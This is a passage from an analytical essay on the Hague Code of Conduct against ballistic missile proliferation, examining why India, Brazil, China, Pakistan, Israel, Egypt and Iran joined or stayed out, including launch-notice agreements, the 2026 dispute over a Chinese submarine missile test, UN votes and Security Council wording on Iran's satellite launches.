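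American suspicions of India had some basis too, because less than two years before the contract India had test-flown the Agni missile with a first stage from its satellite launcher. The affair is still good evidence for India's practical claim, because suppliers applied a missile control to an engine that no missile designer was likely to want. But the controls were the MTCR's guidelines and an American sanctions law, and the Code did not yet exist.

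### Brazil's launcher

It is harder to tell how much export controls set Brazil back. Blokhina, Myslyaeva and Akhmedov (2025) conclude that American sanctions imposed in 1987 changed the course of the country's space policy, but they also blame accidents, meagre funding and a shortage of skilled staff. In August 1990 the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1990) told its embassy in Washington that a lack of money and people was the main cause of the launcher's delay, alongside the MTCR's restrictions. This is probably the best evidence on the point, because the ministry had good reason to blame foreigners but mostly didn't, and it was writing privately to its own embassy.

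American export restrictions did cover Brazil's space programme. In a June 1992 cable, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Brazilian diplomats reported that new American export rules contained a list headed "Missile Technology Projects". The list included Brazil's VLS satellite launcher and Sonda research rockets, along with several military missiles.

That list was insulting to a civilian programme, but Brazil itself had made its space programme hard to distinguish from missile development. *About the Hague Code of Conduct*, by Héau and Maitre, describes how Brazilian firms developed short- and medium-range missiles from the Sonda rockets between about 1985 and 1995. It also mentions suspicions that Brazilian firms had helped Iraq's missile programme.

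Brazil ended its missile work and joined the MTCR in 1995, but this did not win American support for its launcher. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) told its diplomats that the United States "does not support" Brazil's own launcher programme. This was consistent with the policy the Clinton administration had announced in 1993, that the United States would not encourage new launcher programmes even in MTCR countries, although it would consider individual exports to them. So when British and German diplomats said in 2002 that the Code did not block the peaceful use of space, Brazil had already belonged for seven years to a regime whose members gave a similar assurance.

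### The statements of 2002

In October 2002 several governments raised the issue in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Brazil spoke of the "legitimate aspirations of all states" to benefit from peaceful space technology. India complained of "excessive reliance on export controls" by select groups of countries, and said that denying dual-use technology had done immense damage to peaceful development.

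India's foreign ministry announced on 15 November, ten days before the Code opened, that India would not take part. It said the final document referred to missile development and space launchers "without the proper distinction", and that India could not accept this "amalgamation" or the "implied questioning of the right to peaceful uses of technology". Brazil had similar concerns and was the only one of the MTCR's 33 members to stay away.

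South Africa and Argentina, which had both given up their own rocket programmes, shared the worry but subscribed at once. South Africa had told the First Committee that early drafts did not deal adequately with the peaceful benefits of space. At the launching conference, Argentina argued that suppliers should consider a state's "general behaviour" when deciding whether to cooperate with it. Smith considers this a natural position for a country that had renounced ballistic missiles, joined the MTCR and still found that export controls blocked its access to launcher technology. Argentina had already left the developing countries' group in 1995, during the negotiations on the UN declaration, because it wanted a softer approach.

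| State | Hague Code | MTCR | Launcher programme in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Joined 2016 | Joined 2016 | Yes, already reaching orbit |
| Brazil | Outside | Joined 1995 | Yes, had not reached orbit |
| South Africa | Joined 2002 | Joined 1995 | Abandoned |
| Argentina | Joined 2002 | Joined 1993 | Abandoned |

Of these four states, those with launchers to protect stayed out and the others joined, which suggests that India and Brazil took the objection seriously. But wanting a launcher didn't always keep a country out, since South Korea was also developing one in 2002 and the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference* lists it among the founding subscribers.

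### Whether the text draws the distinction

Smith found India's stated reason "a little spurious", because the drafters had carefully distinguished launchers from missiles. The text mostly supports him. Subscribing states promise restraint and reductions only for missiles, and launchers have their own clauses on assistance and yearly declarations. India could fairly have resented the previous draft's claim of "similarities" between launcher and missile programmes, but the negotiators removed it from the final version, as Kerr reports in *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*.

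India still had a point about two passages. The clause on pre-launch notification, the Code's most demanding routine duty, covers missiles and space launchers in one sentence and on the same terms. The wording on access to space also became weaker during the negotiations. In the draft that Smith discussed in early 2002, states "must be able to continue to reap the benefits" of space, but in the text that SIPRI reprinted, they "should not be excluded" from using those benefits. Smith's view that the Code clearly endorses a right to peaceful use therefore seems too strong, since the adopted text does not mention such a right.

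Smith argues that India and Brazil wanted rocket technology, and that the drafters acknowledged its peaceful uses without offering states more of it in return for subscribing. He suggests that this was a bigger problem than the Code's wording. Britain assured the launching conference that genuine civilian programmes had nothing to fear. Smith replies that this assurance concerned access to space, while the dispute was over access to technology. Before the conference, the drafters had removed the section on cooperation, the only part of the Code that might have offered that access.

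India's behaviour fits this reading. It was already exchanging notices of missile tests with Pakistan, its main rival, so it had no objection in principle to announcing launches. Its speech to the First Committee was mainly about export controls.

India may also have had a motive unrelated to space. Shortly before the EU's talks with India, an EU official told reporters that one country feared the Code would force it to abide by other agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The official did not name the country, but Smith thought it was India or, if not, almost certainly Pakistan. If it was India, the complaint about launchers was only part of the reason for its refusal, and perhaps the easiest part to state in public.

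### India joins in 2016

India joined the Code roughly when joining began to help it gain access to technology, even though the text had not changed. This is what one would expect if India mainly wanted access.

India announced on 2 June 2016 that it had subscribed to the Code. The subscribing states can amend the Code by consensus, but they had not changed the passages India had objected to. *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (Arms Control Association, 2016) quoted the commitment to restraint that summer, and the wording is identical to the 2002 text. A single clause still covers notification for both space launch vehicles and ballistic missiles.

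India's foreign ministry spokesman told journalists that joining the code "signals our readiness to further strengthen the global non-proliferation regimes", The Hindu reported. The government added that joining would not affect national security or India's missile programmes, according to India Writes' *India joins Hague Code of Conduct*. This assurance was meant for a domestic audience and concerned missiles, whereas the 2002 complaint had been about launchers.

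India's more immediate reason for joining the Code was that it wanted to enter the MTCR. It had applied in June 2015. According to the Arms Control Association, India said at the time that its space programme was suffering because it was not a member. Italy blocked the application that October over an unrelated matter. *India Signs Hague Code of Conduct* (Roychaudhury, 2016) described subscription to the Code as a step towards admission. India entered the MTCR on 27 June 2016, less than four weeks after announcing that it had joined the Code.

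An official familiar with India's application told the Arms Control Association that one of the primary motivations was to strengthen India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that supply nuclear technology. That bid failed the same month. Smith's diagnosis therefore seems broadly right but too narrow, since India was also seeking recognition as a responsible nuclear power.

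India's earlier objection may have been sincere even though it later changed course, since a government can dislike a text and still accept it to get something it values more. The same party led the government in 2002 and in 2016, so a change of party doesn't explain the shift, but India's circumstances were very different. In January 2011 the United States removed several ISRO units from its list of foreign organisations that need special export licences. Three years later India had a working cryogenic engine of its own. By 2016 it had much less to lose from a supplier's suspicion and was becoming a possible supplier itself.

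It is unclear what India's space programme gained. Membership gave India a say in the MTCR's decisions, which need consensus, but no entitlement to technology. According to the regime's own summary, quoted by the Arms Control Association, its guidelines "do not distinguish between exports to Partners and exports to non-Partners". In February 2017 India put 104 satellites into orbit with one rocket, and that June it reached orbit with a heavier launcher that used a larger Indian-built cryogenic stage. ISRO had begun work on both rockets long before 2016, so these successes show only that subscribing did no visible harm.

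### Brazil stays outside

Brazil has still not subscribed to the Code, although it belongs to an arrangement that controls launchers more strictly. Richard Speier, a former US Defense Department official, told Kerr that the Code's milder treatment of launchers was a defect. Since Brazil already accepts the stricter controls, the severity of the Code's rules is unlikely to be its main reason for staying out.

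Héau and Maitre list the concerns that the four Latin American states outside the Code have raised: that it could infringe the right to use civilian launch technology, that it was written outside the United Nations, that its scope is limited, and that it does little for nuclear disarmament in the short term. They see no opposition to the Code's substance, because Brazil has voted for most of the UN resolutions that support it. Héau and Maitre are writing for a project that promotes subscription to the Code, and voting for a resolution commits a government to less than joining does. Still, it's hard to believe that Brazil would keep voting for an instrument it considered a serious threat to its space programme.

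Brazil has instead pursued the complaint about space launchers inside the MTCR. When the other members chose Brazil to succeed Switzerland as chair, its government promised to balance the control of missile technology with "the right to exchange, access and develop" it for legitimate purposes, including space programmes. India had made a similar demand from outside the regime.

In practice, the controls that have mattered for Brazil are American licensing rules. Brazil's Alcântara launch centre is near the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket the most help. But under the policy the US State Department described in 2009, the United States would not authorise launches from Alcântara of American satellites, or foreign satellites with American-licensed components, until a Technology Safeguards Agreement was in force. The two countries had signed such an agreement in 2000, but Brazil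 had not ratified it. Because American parts are so common in satellites, the policy shut the base out of most of the commercial market.

Brazil and the United States signed a new technology safeguards agreement on 18 March 2019, and it entered into force that December. According to Host's *Brazil, US sign space technology safeguard agreement*, which cites the State Department's announcement, the agreement is meant to let American companies launch from Alcântara while handling their technology in line with US non-proliferation policy and the MTCR. Brazil can now sell the use of its site, but the agreement doesn't settle its complaint about technology, because the safeguards exist to keep American rocket technology out of Brazilian hands.

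Brazil also got the agreement, which it had needed for nearly twenty years, without subscribing to the Code. The US government could have required Brazil to subscribe first if it had treated subscription as a test of good faith.

Other Brazilian complaints also concern national rules or foreign pressure. An official of the Brazilian space agency told SpaceNews that ITAR, the US arms export regulations, was a problem whenever Brazil tried to buy parts. In *Encapsulated by great powers*, de Paula (2026) argues that outside pressure undermined a joint venture with Ukraine to launch Ukrainian rockets from Alcântara.

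### Has the Code itself held anyone back?

There is no documented case of the Code itself, rather than the MTCR or a supplier's own laws, harming a subscribing state's space programme. South Korea and New Zealand both subscribed in 2002, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *A component of international space law* lists them among the newest countries to reach orbit. New Zealand did so with Electron, a commercial rocket from Rocket Lab, which has strong American ties, so its experience is weak evidence of how a developing country that has to look for suppliers would fare.

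South Korea is a better test because it did face a serious restriction. A bilateral understanding with the United States limited the solid-fuel rockets it could build, including space launchers, until the two governments lifted the limit on launchers in 2020. South Korea had belonged to the Code for eighteen years by then, and its membership had neither caused the restriction nor removed it.

The Code could do harm if a supplier used its clause on vigilance as a reason to refuse a sale. But nearly every subscribing state with launcher technology to sell also belongs to the MTCR and would probably refuse the most sensitive sales anyway, so any separate effect of the Code is small. It would also be almost impossible to detect, because a refusal influenced by the Code would look like an ordinary MTCR refusal. Most refusals never become public, and some buyers presumably don't ask when they expect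 to be refused. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

Recent changes in access have come from suppliers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued guidance on applying the MTCR. It gave American officials more room to approve, case by case, exports of the most tightly controlled items, including launcher technology, to partners with good non-proliferation records and strong export controls. American officials told India that the change would help commercial space cooperation. The guidance comes close to Argentina's request in 2002 that suppliers judge a state by its general behaviour, although it leaves the judgement with the supplier and gives no country a right to buy.

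## China, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt: secrecy, cruise missiles and an unequal process

Four other states with ballistic missiles stayed out of the Code in 2002, mostly for reasons that had little to do with space. China objected to compulsory openness, and Israel objected to openness that did not begin in its own region. Pakistan objected that the Code omitted cruise missiles, and both Pakistan and Egypt complained about how the drafters had run the talks. Of the four, only China and Israel had space launchers and could have made India's complaint.

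### A draft that outsiders could hardly change

According to Ahlström, MTCR members worried in 2000 that other states would confuse the "message" with the "messenger" and distrust anything the members wrote, because many of those states considered the regime discriminatory. But the members wanted a quick result, which ruled out both the Conference on Disarmament and a special diplomatic conference, and no other international forum had the technical experts.

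Finland, which chaired the MTCR after the Helsinki meeting, circulated the draft to non-members for comment, and in May 2001 Poland held a round table in Warsaw for 53 of them. Most of the replies were general and preliminary, because non-members didn't want to work on a text before they knew how they could influence it. The MTCR members didn't settle that question until their September 2001 meeting in Ottawa, where they also approved their final draft.

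They also decided at Ottawa that any amendment would need consensus and that the Code would open on a date fixed in advance. Ahlström calls these rules "reverse consensus" and a "guillotine", and considers both new to multilateral arms control. In an ordinary negotiation by consensus, one government can block a text, so a dissatisfied state can hold out for changes. Under the Ottawa rules, one government could block any change to the draft, and a dissatisfied state gained nothing by holding out because the Code would open on the fixed date anyway.

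The drafters adopted these rules because they feared that one hostile state would take the draft "hostage". The rules in effect gave a veto to the participants most satisfied with the draft. Smith reports that the United States said flatly that it would reject any substantial changes, which was enough to block them under a consensus rule.

The two large meetings of 2002 were not formal negotiations. Delegations in Paris commented on the draft, France amended it in response, and delegations in Madrid commented again. Denmark, which then held the EU presidency, consulted individual governments, including China, India, Israel and Egypt. None of those four subscribed. Yet the EU had promised in July 2001 to support "an ad hoc international negotiating process", so a government could reasonably have arrived in Paris expecting to negotiate.

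Egypt complained about this mismatch in October 2002, when its representative told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that Egypt had taken part in good faith, but that the efforts "always fell short of the necessary requirements of a multilateral exercise". This seems a fair description of the procedure. Smith finds that the Paris and Madrid meetings changed little or nothing in the text, except to remove the section on cooperation. That slightly understates the changes, because Ahlström credits the wider consultations with the preamble. Its references to the UN Charter were probably meant in part to reassure states that feared the Code would be used as a pretext for force. But the preamble was an easy concession for the drafters, and it required no state to change its conduct.

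The drafters could reply that an open negotiation would probably have produced nothing. Several delegations in Paris, like Iran, would have preferred to deal with missiles at the United Nations. A UN panel of experts, whose members included the United States, India and Pakistan, was already working on the issue. It reported in July 2002, and South Africa's delegate told the First Committee that the panel "could not agree on a single recommendation" or even on the nature of the problem. About fourteen months after Ottawa, the MTCR members had a working agreement with 93 subscribers, but most of the states whose missiles worried them had not joined. John Bolton, the American delegate at the launch, said his government was "not concerned" about the absentees.

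Even a fairer procedure might not have brought in many of the states that stayed out. Delegations in Madrid disagreed most about the section on transparency, which some found too weak and others too intrusive, and no single text could have satisfied both groups. China and Israel both found it too intrusive, and better-run meetings would not have removed their reasons for secrecy.

### Pakistan: cruise missiles, haste and other treaties

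Pakistan's main stated reason for not joining, according to Ahlström, was that the Code left out cruise missiles. This was a reasonable criticism of a code against missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, but it's less convincing as a reason to stay out, because Pakistan later accepted the same omission in an agreement with India. The two countries were already telling each other about missile tests in 2002, and in 2005 they signed a formal agreement that requires at least three days' notice, but only for ballistic missiles.

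Pakistan also told Global Security Newswire that the short series of meetings had not taken its concerns into account. The fixed launch date lends some support to this complaint, since the drafters allowed less than ten months between the Paris conference and the opening of the Code.

Smith says Pakistan had also expressed concern that subscribing might tie it to agreements it had rejected, above all the NPT. The adopted text gives little ground for this concern, since subscribers do not undertake to join any treaty on nuclear weapons. India has belonged to the Code since 2016 while remaining outside the NPT. Pakistan did not have that example in 2002, but it has been able to observe India's experience for ten years.

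In the First Committee debate of October 2002, Pakistan joined Brazil, India and South Africa in stressing the peaceful benefits of space technology. Pakistan had no launcher, so it was defending a future option. But when it refused to join the Code a few weeks later, it cited cruise missiles and the meetings as its reasons.

Smith argues that the Code's measures cannot have kept Pakistan and India away, since the two already gave each other notice of tests. He blames the Code's origin in the MTCR and a wider sense of discrimination in nuclear disarmament, export controls and access to launcher technology. On this account, space is one part of Pakistan's general grievance against the supplier states. The explanation also fits the 2005 agreement, which Pakistan negotiated as an equal with India, a state with no more standing in the MTCR than Pakistan had.

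### Israel: openness in a hostile region

Israel objected to the transparency measures. According to Ahlström, it argued that the Code would "harm its national security" and did not suit "the political reality in the Middle East". In a submission to the UN, Israel accepted that confidence-building measures could be useful in dealing with missiles, but insisted that they should begin at the regional level. The Code's measures are the same for every subscriber, so Israel could not adapt them to its region.

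Libya subscribed to the Code at its launch, while Egypt, Iran and Syria stayed out. If Israel had joined, it would have committed to giving Libya a yearly account of its missile policy and notice of each test, while the other three, which also had missiles, would have had no such commitment to Israel. A regional agreement could have made the exchange mutual, but it would have been far harder to reach, and a government that insists on a regional agreement first can postpone a global one indefinitely.

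Israel also neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Even a vague outline of its ballistic missile policy would invite questions about what the missiles are for.

Japan had a similar worry but still joined. It told the UN that some confidence-building measures "could have adverse implications for regional security". For instance, a launch notice that arrived during a crisis might look like a threat. Smith reports that concerns of this kind led Japan and others to insist on the clause denying that transparency justifies a missile programme, which met part of Japan's concern. Israel wanted regional arrangements to come before global ones, which no clause in a global code could have provided.

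Israel's stated objections were to disclosure and to the global setting, although the Code's pairing of space launchers with ballistic missiles could have embarrassed Israel at least as much as it could India. Israel had its own satellite launcher in 2002, closely related to its missiles.

### China: open about intentions, secretive about capabilities

China wanted the Code's transparency measures to be optional. According to Ahlström, it declined to join when the drafters did not accept this. Smith thinks China and Israel refused for much the same reason, since neither could choose only the measures that fitted its security strategy. He also points out that optional measures would have made the Code even weaker.

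Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, found only two official Chinese statements about the Code after its adoption. In 2004 China said that it agreed with the Code's aim but had not joined because "some of China's concerns had not been solved", without naming them. In 2011 it said its missile export policy was in line with the Code's purposes, but gave no reason for staying outside.

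China's silence could be deliberate. Bondaz and colleagues argue that China has no strong case against a lenient and widely supported agreement, and that explaining its refusal would damage its image as a responsible nuclear power, especially among developing countries. They also found that Chinese specialists rarely discuss the Code. Two researchers in Shanghai who did so in 2013 called it useless because it was not legally binding and did not include Brazil and India. Officials may therefore simply attach little importance to the Code. Bondaz and colleagues, who wrote with EU funding for an institute that promotes subscription, may overestimate how much thought Beijing gives to the Code.

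Their account of China's attitude to openness is better supported, because Chinese officials have explained it themselves. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in 2020 that transparency has two dimensions, "number" and "doctrine". China publishes white papers on its doctrine and promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never published an estimate of the size of its nuclear or missile arsenal.

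The military argument for secrecy is that a small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of it would survive one. An enemy that knew how many missiles China had, where it kept them and how well they worked could plan to destroy them before launch or shoot them down afterwards. Secrecy makes such a plan riskier, which partly makes up for China's small number of missiles. The argument's weakness is that a government can change its doctrine quickly, and other countries can hardly check a promise about it in advance. Declaring its intentions is therefore less risky for China than disclosing details of its missiles, but also less reassuring to other countries.

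Most of the Code's transparency measures, such as launch notices and yearly launch totals, concern capabilities. A subscriber need not disclose how many missiles it owns or where they are, and subscribers' declarations vary widely in detail. Bondaz and colleagues suggest that China may fear pressure from other members to reveal more over time.

Disclosing its yearly launch figures would alone be awkward for China. Bondaz and colleagues cite American reports that China tested up to 100 ballistic missiles in 2019 and 220 in 2020, more than any other country, and announced very few of them. As a subscriber, China would have had to account for about four launches a week in 2020, and every other member could have compared that total with its own. The promise of "maximum possible restraint" would also be hard to reconcile with an arsenal that is growing in size and variety.

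In their interviews, Bondaz and colleagues found a Chinese concern that governments might gradually come to treat the Code like the MTCR and use it to tighten controls on transfers of missile technology. This is the closest China comes to the peaceful-use objection. Bondaz and colleagues compare it with the view in Brazil and Indonesia that the Code is a cartel that denies emerging countries access to launchers.

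China's position is very different from Brazil's. It put its first satellite into orbit in 1970 and carried out 39 space launches in 2020, against 44 by the United States, so foreign suppliers could not keep it out of space. China is also a supplier, and Bondaz and colleagues list reported transfers of its missile technology to Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but members turned it down, partly because of this export record. India worried about the Code's vigilance clause as a buyer, whereas China would have had to exercise that vigilance over its own sales.

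### China's launch notices to Russia

China accepts launch notices in principle, since it exchanges them with Russia. Their agreement entered into force on 16 December 2010, and the two governments renewed it ten years later. It covers space launchers and ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km. China must give notice only of launches towards Russia, roughly northwards, and a similar limit applies to Russian launches. Either side may withhold notice in "exceptional cases".

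The table compares this agreement with the Code, the agreement between India and Pakistan, and the request that 41 states made in August 2026.

| | Hague Code | India and Pakistan, 2005 | Russia and China, 2010 | Request by 41 states, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Ballistic, no stated range | Ballistic | Ballistic, over 2,000 km | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic |
| Space launchers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
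| Minimum notice | None | Three days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | All subscribers | The other party | The other party | Affected states |

Bondaz and colleagues consider China's agreement with Russia the least ambitious of its kind, and mention doubts about how much notice China gives in practice. But in that agreement China accepted a deadline for giving notice, which the Code lacks, and agreed to cover missiles and space launchers together, which India had found unacceptable. This is strong evidence that China's real difficulty with the Code is neither the joint coverage nor the principle of advance notice.

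The biggest difference is that a notice under the Russian agreement goes to one friendly government, while a notice under the Code goes to every subscriber, including the United States and Japan. In 2019 China's disarmament ambassador called "sufficient mutual trust" a precondition for transparency. On that principle, China will notify its rivals least, although a false alarm would be most dangerous between rivals. Russia is partly a special case, because it borders China and has radars that would detect a missile coming north.

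The United States has sought a similar arrangement with China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, American officials proposed launch notifications and a crisis hotline at a meeting in November 2023. China declined a follow-up meeting.

### The dispute over the submarine missile test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear submarine launched a ballistic missile towards the Pacific, according to Jiji Press's *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. IANS's *China missile test draws US warning* reports that Tommy Pigott, a US State Department spokesman, described the missile as unarmed and of intercontinental range, and called China's nuclear build-up "rapid and opaque". China had warned several governments and temporarily restricted shipping and air traffic around the test area, but the United States complained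 that it had received only a few hours' notice.

The United States then initiated a joint statement in response (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), and a US delegate read it out at the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August. The 41 governments behind it did not name China. They referred to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" and said that testing nuclear-capable missiles without sufficient notice and detail was dangerous and increased the risk of miscalculation.

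They asked for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. According to the text published by Finland's foreign ministry, they wanted each notice to include the details the Code requires and asked for clear warnings to pilots and sailors. The request has no legal force, although the Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches* described it as a demand.

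The 41 signatories, all of which subscribe to the Code, included Japan, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines, Palau and the Marshall Islands. India and Russia also subscribe to the Code but did not sign. In its *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) separately encouraged China to join the Code.

China's ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied on the same day. *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports his argument that the Code is a voluntary political commitment to which China has not subscribed. China had nevertheless notified the United States and others before the test, which Li called a gesture of goodwill. He accused the Americans of "microphone diplomacy" and of neglecting their own notification duties.

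Li also said that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. He was presumably counting only long flights over the open ocean. Bondaz and colleagues listed at least seven models of land-based intercontinental missile in Chinese service in 2021, and China would not have fielded that many after only three test flights.

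China is right on the legal point. The Code does not apply to a state outside it, and even subscribers have not agreed on 24 hours' notice. Li's charge also has some substance, since the United States was itself slow to give notice under the Code. But these points show only that China had no duty to give more notice, not why it should refuse to, particularly when it has promised Russia the same 24 hours.

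The next day, the Global Times editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026) cited unnamed analysts who see the request for longer notice as an attempt to probe China's nuclear secrets. It also argued that no universal standard exists, because the most demanding American notices go to Russia under agreements between those two countries.

The concern about intelligence is real. The Washington Times (2026) explains that the United States and Russia have deliberately given each other long notice of tests so that each can send ships and aircraft to watch, a practice leaders of both countries have defended as stabilising. More warning of the July launch could have given the Americans more time to collect data on the missile. Bondaz and colleagues had already heard this objection in their interviews.

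An extra day's notice would reveal much more about a missile that comes down inside China than about one fired into the open ocean. A country that fires into the ocean must warn shipping and air traffic to keep clear, and those warnings already show roughly where the missile will land. A test that stays inside China needs no such public warning. In the South Pacific, the extra day would mainly help ships that were already fairly close to observe the test, because a ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 890 km in 24 hours, although aircraft could come from much further away. The 41 governments asked for notice of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles only, so their request left out most of the shorter-range tests that China does not publicise.

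A few hours' notice may be enough to prevent a false alarm if the message reaches the right radar crew, whereas the Norwegian letter of 1994 failed to prevent one despite being sent a month ahead. A full day gives officials time to pass the message on and ask questions about it, and gives ships and aircraft time to move. The 41 governments therefore had a good case for 24 hours, but they went too far in claiming that notice does not constrain any country's military needs. Losing some secrecy is a military disadvantage, even if a small one, for a government that relies on secrecy to protect a smaller arsenal.

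The request also covered Chinese satellite launches, but Li's reported reply dealt only with missiles. If China objected to giving notice of space launches on peaceful-use grounds, this would have been an obvious occasion to say so.

### Votes at the United Nations

China voted for the General Assembly's resolutions supporting the Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008 without joining it. From 2010 to 2020 it abstained every time, and it has never publicly explained the change. The first abstention came on 8 December 2010, eight days before its launch-notification agreement with Russia entered into force, so China was not turning against launch notices in general.

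China is one of the few states that abstain. In 2020, 176 states voted in favour and ten abstained, including China, Pakistan and Syria. In 2024 the First Committee approved the draft by 167 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 172 to 2 on 2 December. Votes in favour fell by four between 2020 and 2024 while the number of subscribers rose by two, but a few absent delegations could account for a difference that small.

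*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), compiled by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors UN disarmament meetings, also lists the governments that explained their votes on the Code. Iran, Indonesia and Brazil did so in the committee, and Russia, the EU and Austria in the full Assembly. China, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt are not listed. The 2024 resolution's reference to a right to use space peacefully addresses Brazil's complaint much better than China's or Israel's, since neither stayed out to protect a space programme. The UN General Assembly put the Code on the agenda again for its 2026 session.

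## Iran's case: satellite launches under a missile ban

Iran opposed the Code more openly than China did. It voted against the UN resolutions supporting the Code in 2004 and 2008, and it promoted a separate UN effort on missiles. It argues that missile rules belong in the UN, that they must cover all missiles, and that launching satellites is a sovereign right. It also has a more concrete grievance about launchers than India or Brazil, because the Security Council has passed resolutions that cover its satellite launches. Those resolutions are separate from the Code and, unlike the Code, can bind a state that never agreed to them.

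### A rival process at the United Nations

Iran attended the Paris meeting of February 2002, but Smith reports that it held to its long-standing view that the UN was the right forum. It withdrew from the June meeting in Madrid at the last minute. Ahlström notes that France had by then deleted the draft's section on cooperation, which left Iran less to bargain over, though this may not be why it withdrew.

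Recent missile use gave solid support to the demand that rules cover all missiles. Alaa Issa, an Egyptian diplomat, pointed out that in the preceding decade missile use had overwhelmingly been "from North to South", by NATO members against Iraq, Afghanistan and Sudan. Smith adds that they used cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover. Iran relies heavily on ballistic missiles, partly to make up for an ageing air force, according to the Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group. A code that covered only ballistic missiles would therefore constrain Iran's main long-range weapon but not the cruise missiles its adversaries preferred. Iran may also have seen that a wider agenda would take much longer to agree.

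In 2000 the General Assembly adopted an Iranian resolution that set up a panel of government experts on missiles. The experts came from 23 states, including Iran, Israel, the United States, China, India and Pakistan, and a Brazilian ambassador chaired the panel. Their report, the United Nations' *The issue of missiles in all its aspects* (2002), had unanimous approval.

The panel agreed that there was "little distinction" between launcher and missile technology, apart from warheads and re-entry vehicles. It also acknowledged that states "have the right to pursue the peaceful uses of space", a right the Code does not state explicitly. India's expert approved both statements in July 2002, four months before his government rejected the Code for its "amalgamation" of missiles and launchers. India and Iran could therefore accept the technical similarity in a UN report that attached no duties to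 it and also affirmed the right to peaceful uses of space.

The panel could not agree on which missiles mattered most. According to its report, some states worried mainly about weapons of mass destruction, others about cruise missiles and drones, and others about conventionally armed missiles. The experts also disagreed about missile defences and about whether the world needed more confidence-building measures. They concluded that no universally accepted norm on missiles existed and did not single out any course of action.

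A second panel met three times in 2004 but could not agree on a report. *A/63/176*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), attributes this to the complexity of the issue. Spies (2007) was more critical, since the panel's only task had been to "explore further" the subject of the first. The third panel reached consensus in 2008. It recommended more deliberation focused on existing and emerging areas of agreement, and said the UN could provide a more structured way of building consensus.

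Iran's delegate praised the third panel that October as the only forum where such diverse states could discuss missiles, according to the United Nations' *Committee Approves 13 Texts, Including Two on Missiles* (2008). He was probably right, but the three panels had produced no rules or launch notices in eight years. The Code had faults, but 130 states had subscribed to it by then.

The two efforts competed for votes in the First Committee. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining.

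| Year | Resolution supporting the Code | UN "Missiles" item |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | None yet | 88–0–57 |
| 2002 | None yet | 90–2–57 |
| 2004 | 137–2–16 | 98–2–60 |
| 2008 | 145–1–20 | 112–9–50 |
| 2024 | 167–1–11 | 155–6–11 |

The United Nations reported that in 2001 several abstainers complained that the missiles resolution mentioned neither proliferation nor the draft Code. In 2004 Iran proposed three amendments to the first resolution supporting the Code. All three failed, and Iran and Egypt voted against the resolution. Johnson (2004), in *Voting commenced on the UN First Committee resolutions on October 26, 2004*, records their argument that the Code was deficient on peaceful uses, cooperation and assistance, and that it ignored cruise missiles. The peaceful-use objection was therefore one of several. In 2008 Iran cast the only vote against the resolution, saying that the sponsors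 had made no substantive changes. Cuba abstained, partly because the text did not address peaceful uses of missile technology.

The high vote for Iran's item in 2024 is less significant than it looks, because governments could support it without committing themselves to anything. The United Nations' draft decision, *Missiles* (2024), recalls eight resolutions on the subject, the last from December 2008. Since then, the Assembly has passed short procedural decisions that keep the item on the agenda.

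### What the Security Council wrote about launches

Iran first put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, the Safir, in February 2009. In June 2010 the Security Council adopted resolution 1929 in response to Iran's refusal to suspend uranium enrichment. Paragraph 9 prohibits any activity related to nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, "including launches using ballistic missile technology".

The paragraph does not mention satellites, but its phrase about launches is more naturally read as covering any rocket built with missile technology, whatever the payload. The Safir was built around the technology of the Shahab-3, a medium-range missile, so the ban covered it. Iran could argue that "including" limits the phrase to launches connected with missiles, but the phrase would then add almost nothing, because a missile test was already an activity related to missiles.

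Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929. They had just negotiated a nuclear fuel exchange with Iran and thought sanctions would wreck it, so Brazil's vote is weak evidence of its views on launchers.

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 endorsed the agreement and, once it took effect in January 2016, ended resolution 1929 and the other sanctions resolutions. An annex to the resolution contained new, much weaker wording on missiles.

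| | Resolution 1929 (2010) | Resolution 2231 (2015), Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Iran "shall not" | Iran "is called upon not to" |
| Missiles concerned | "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" |
| Launches concerned | "using ballistic missile technology" | "using such ballistic missile technology" |
| Duration | No end date | At most until 18 October 2023 |

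The first change turned a prohibition into a request. Resolution 2231 requires states to comply with most of the annex but only calls upon them to comply with the paragraph on missiles. The second change raised the question of what a missile's designer had intended, or at least what the design was for. The third added the word "such", which ties launches to the technology of missiles designed for nuclear weapons, so the paragraph would not cover a launcher built from other missile technology.

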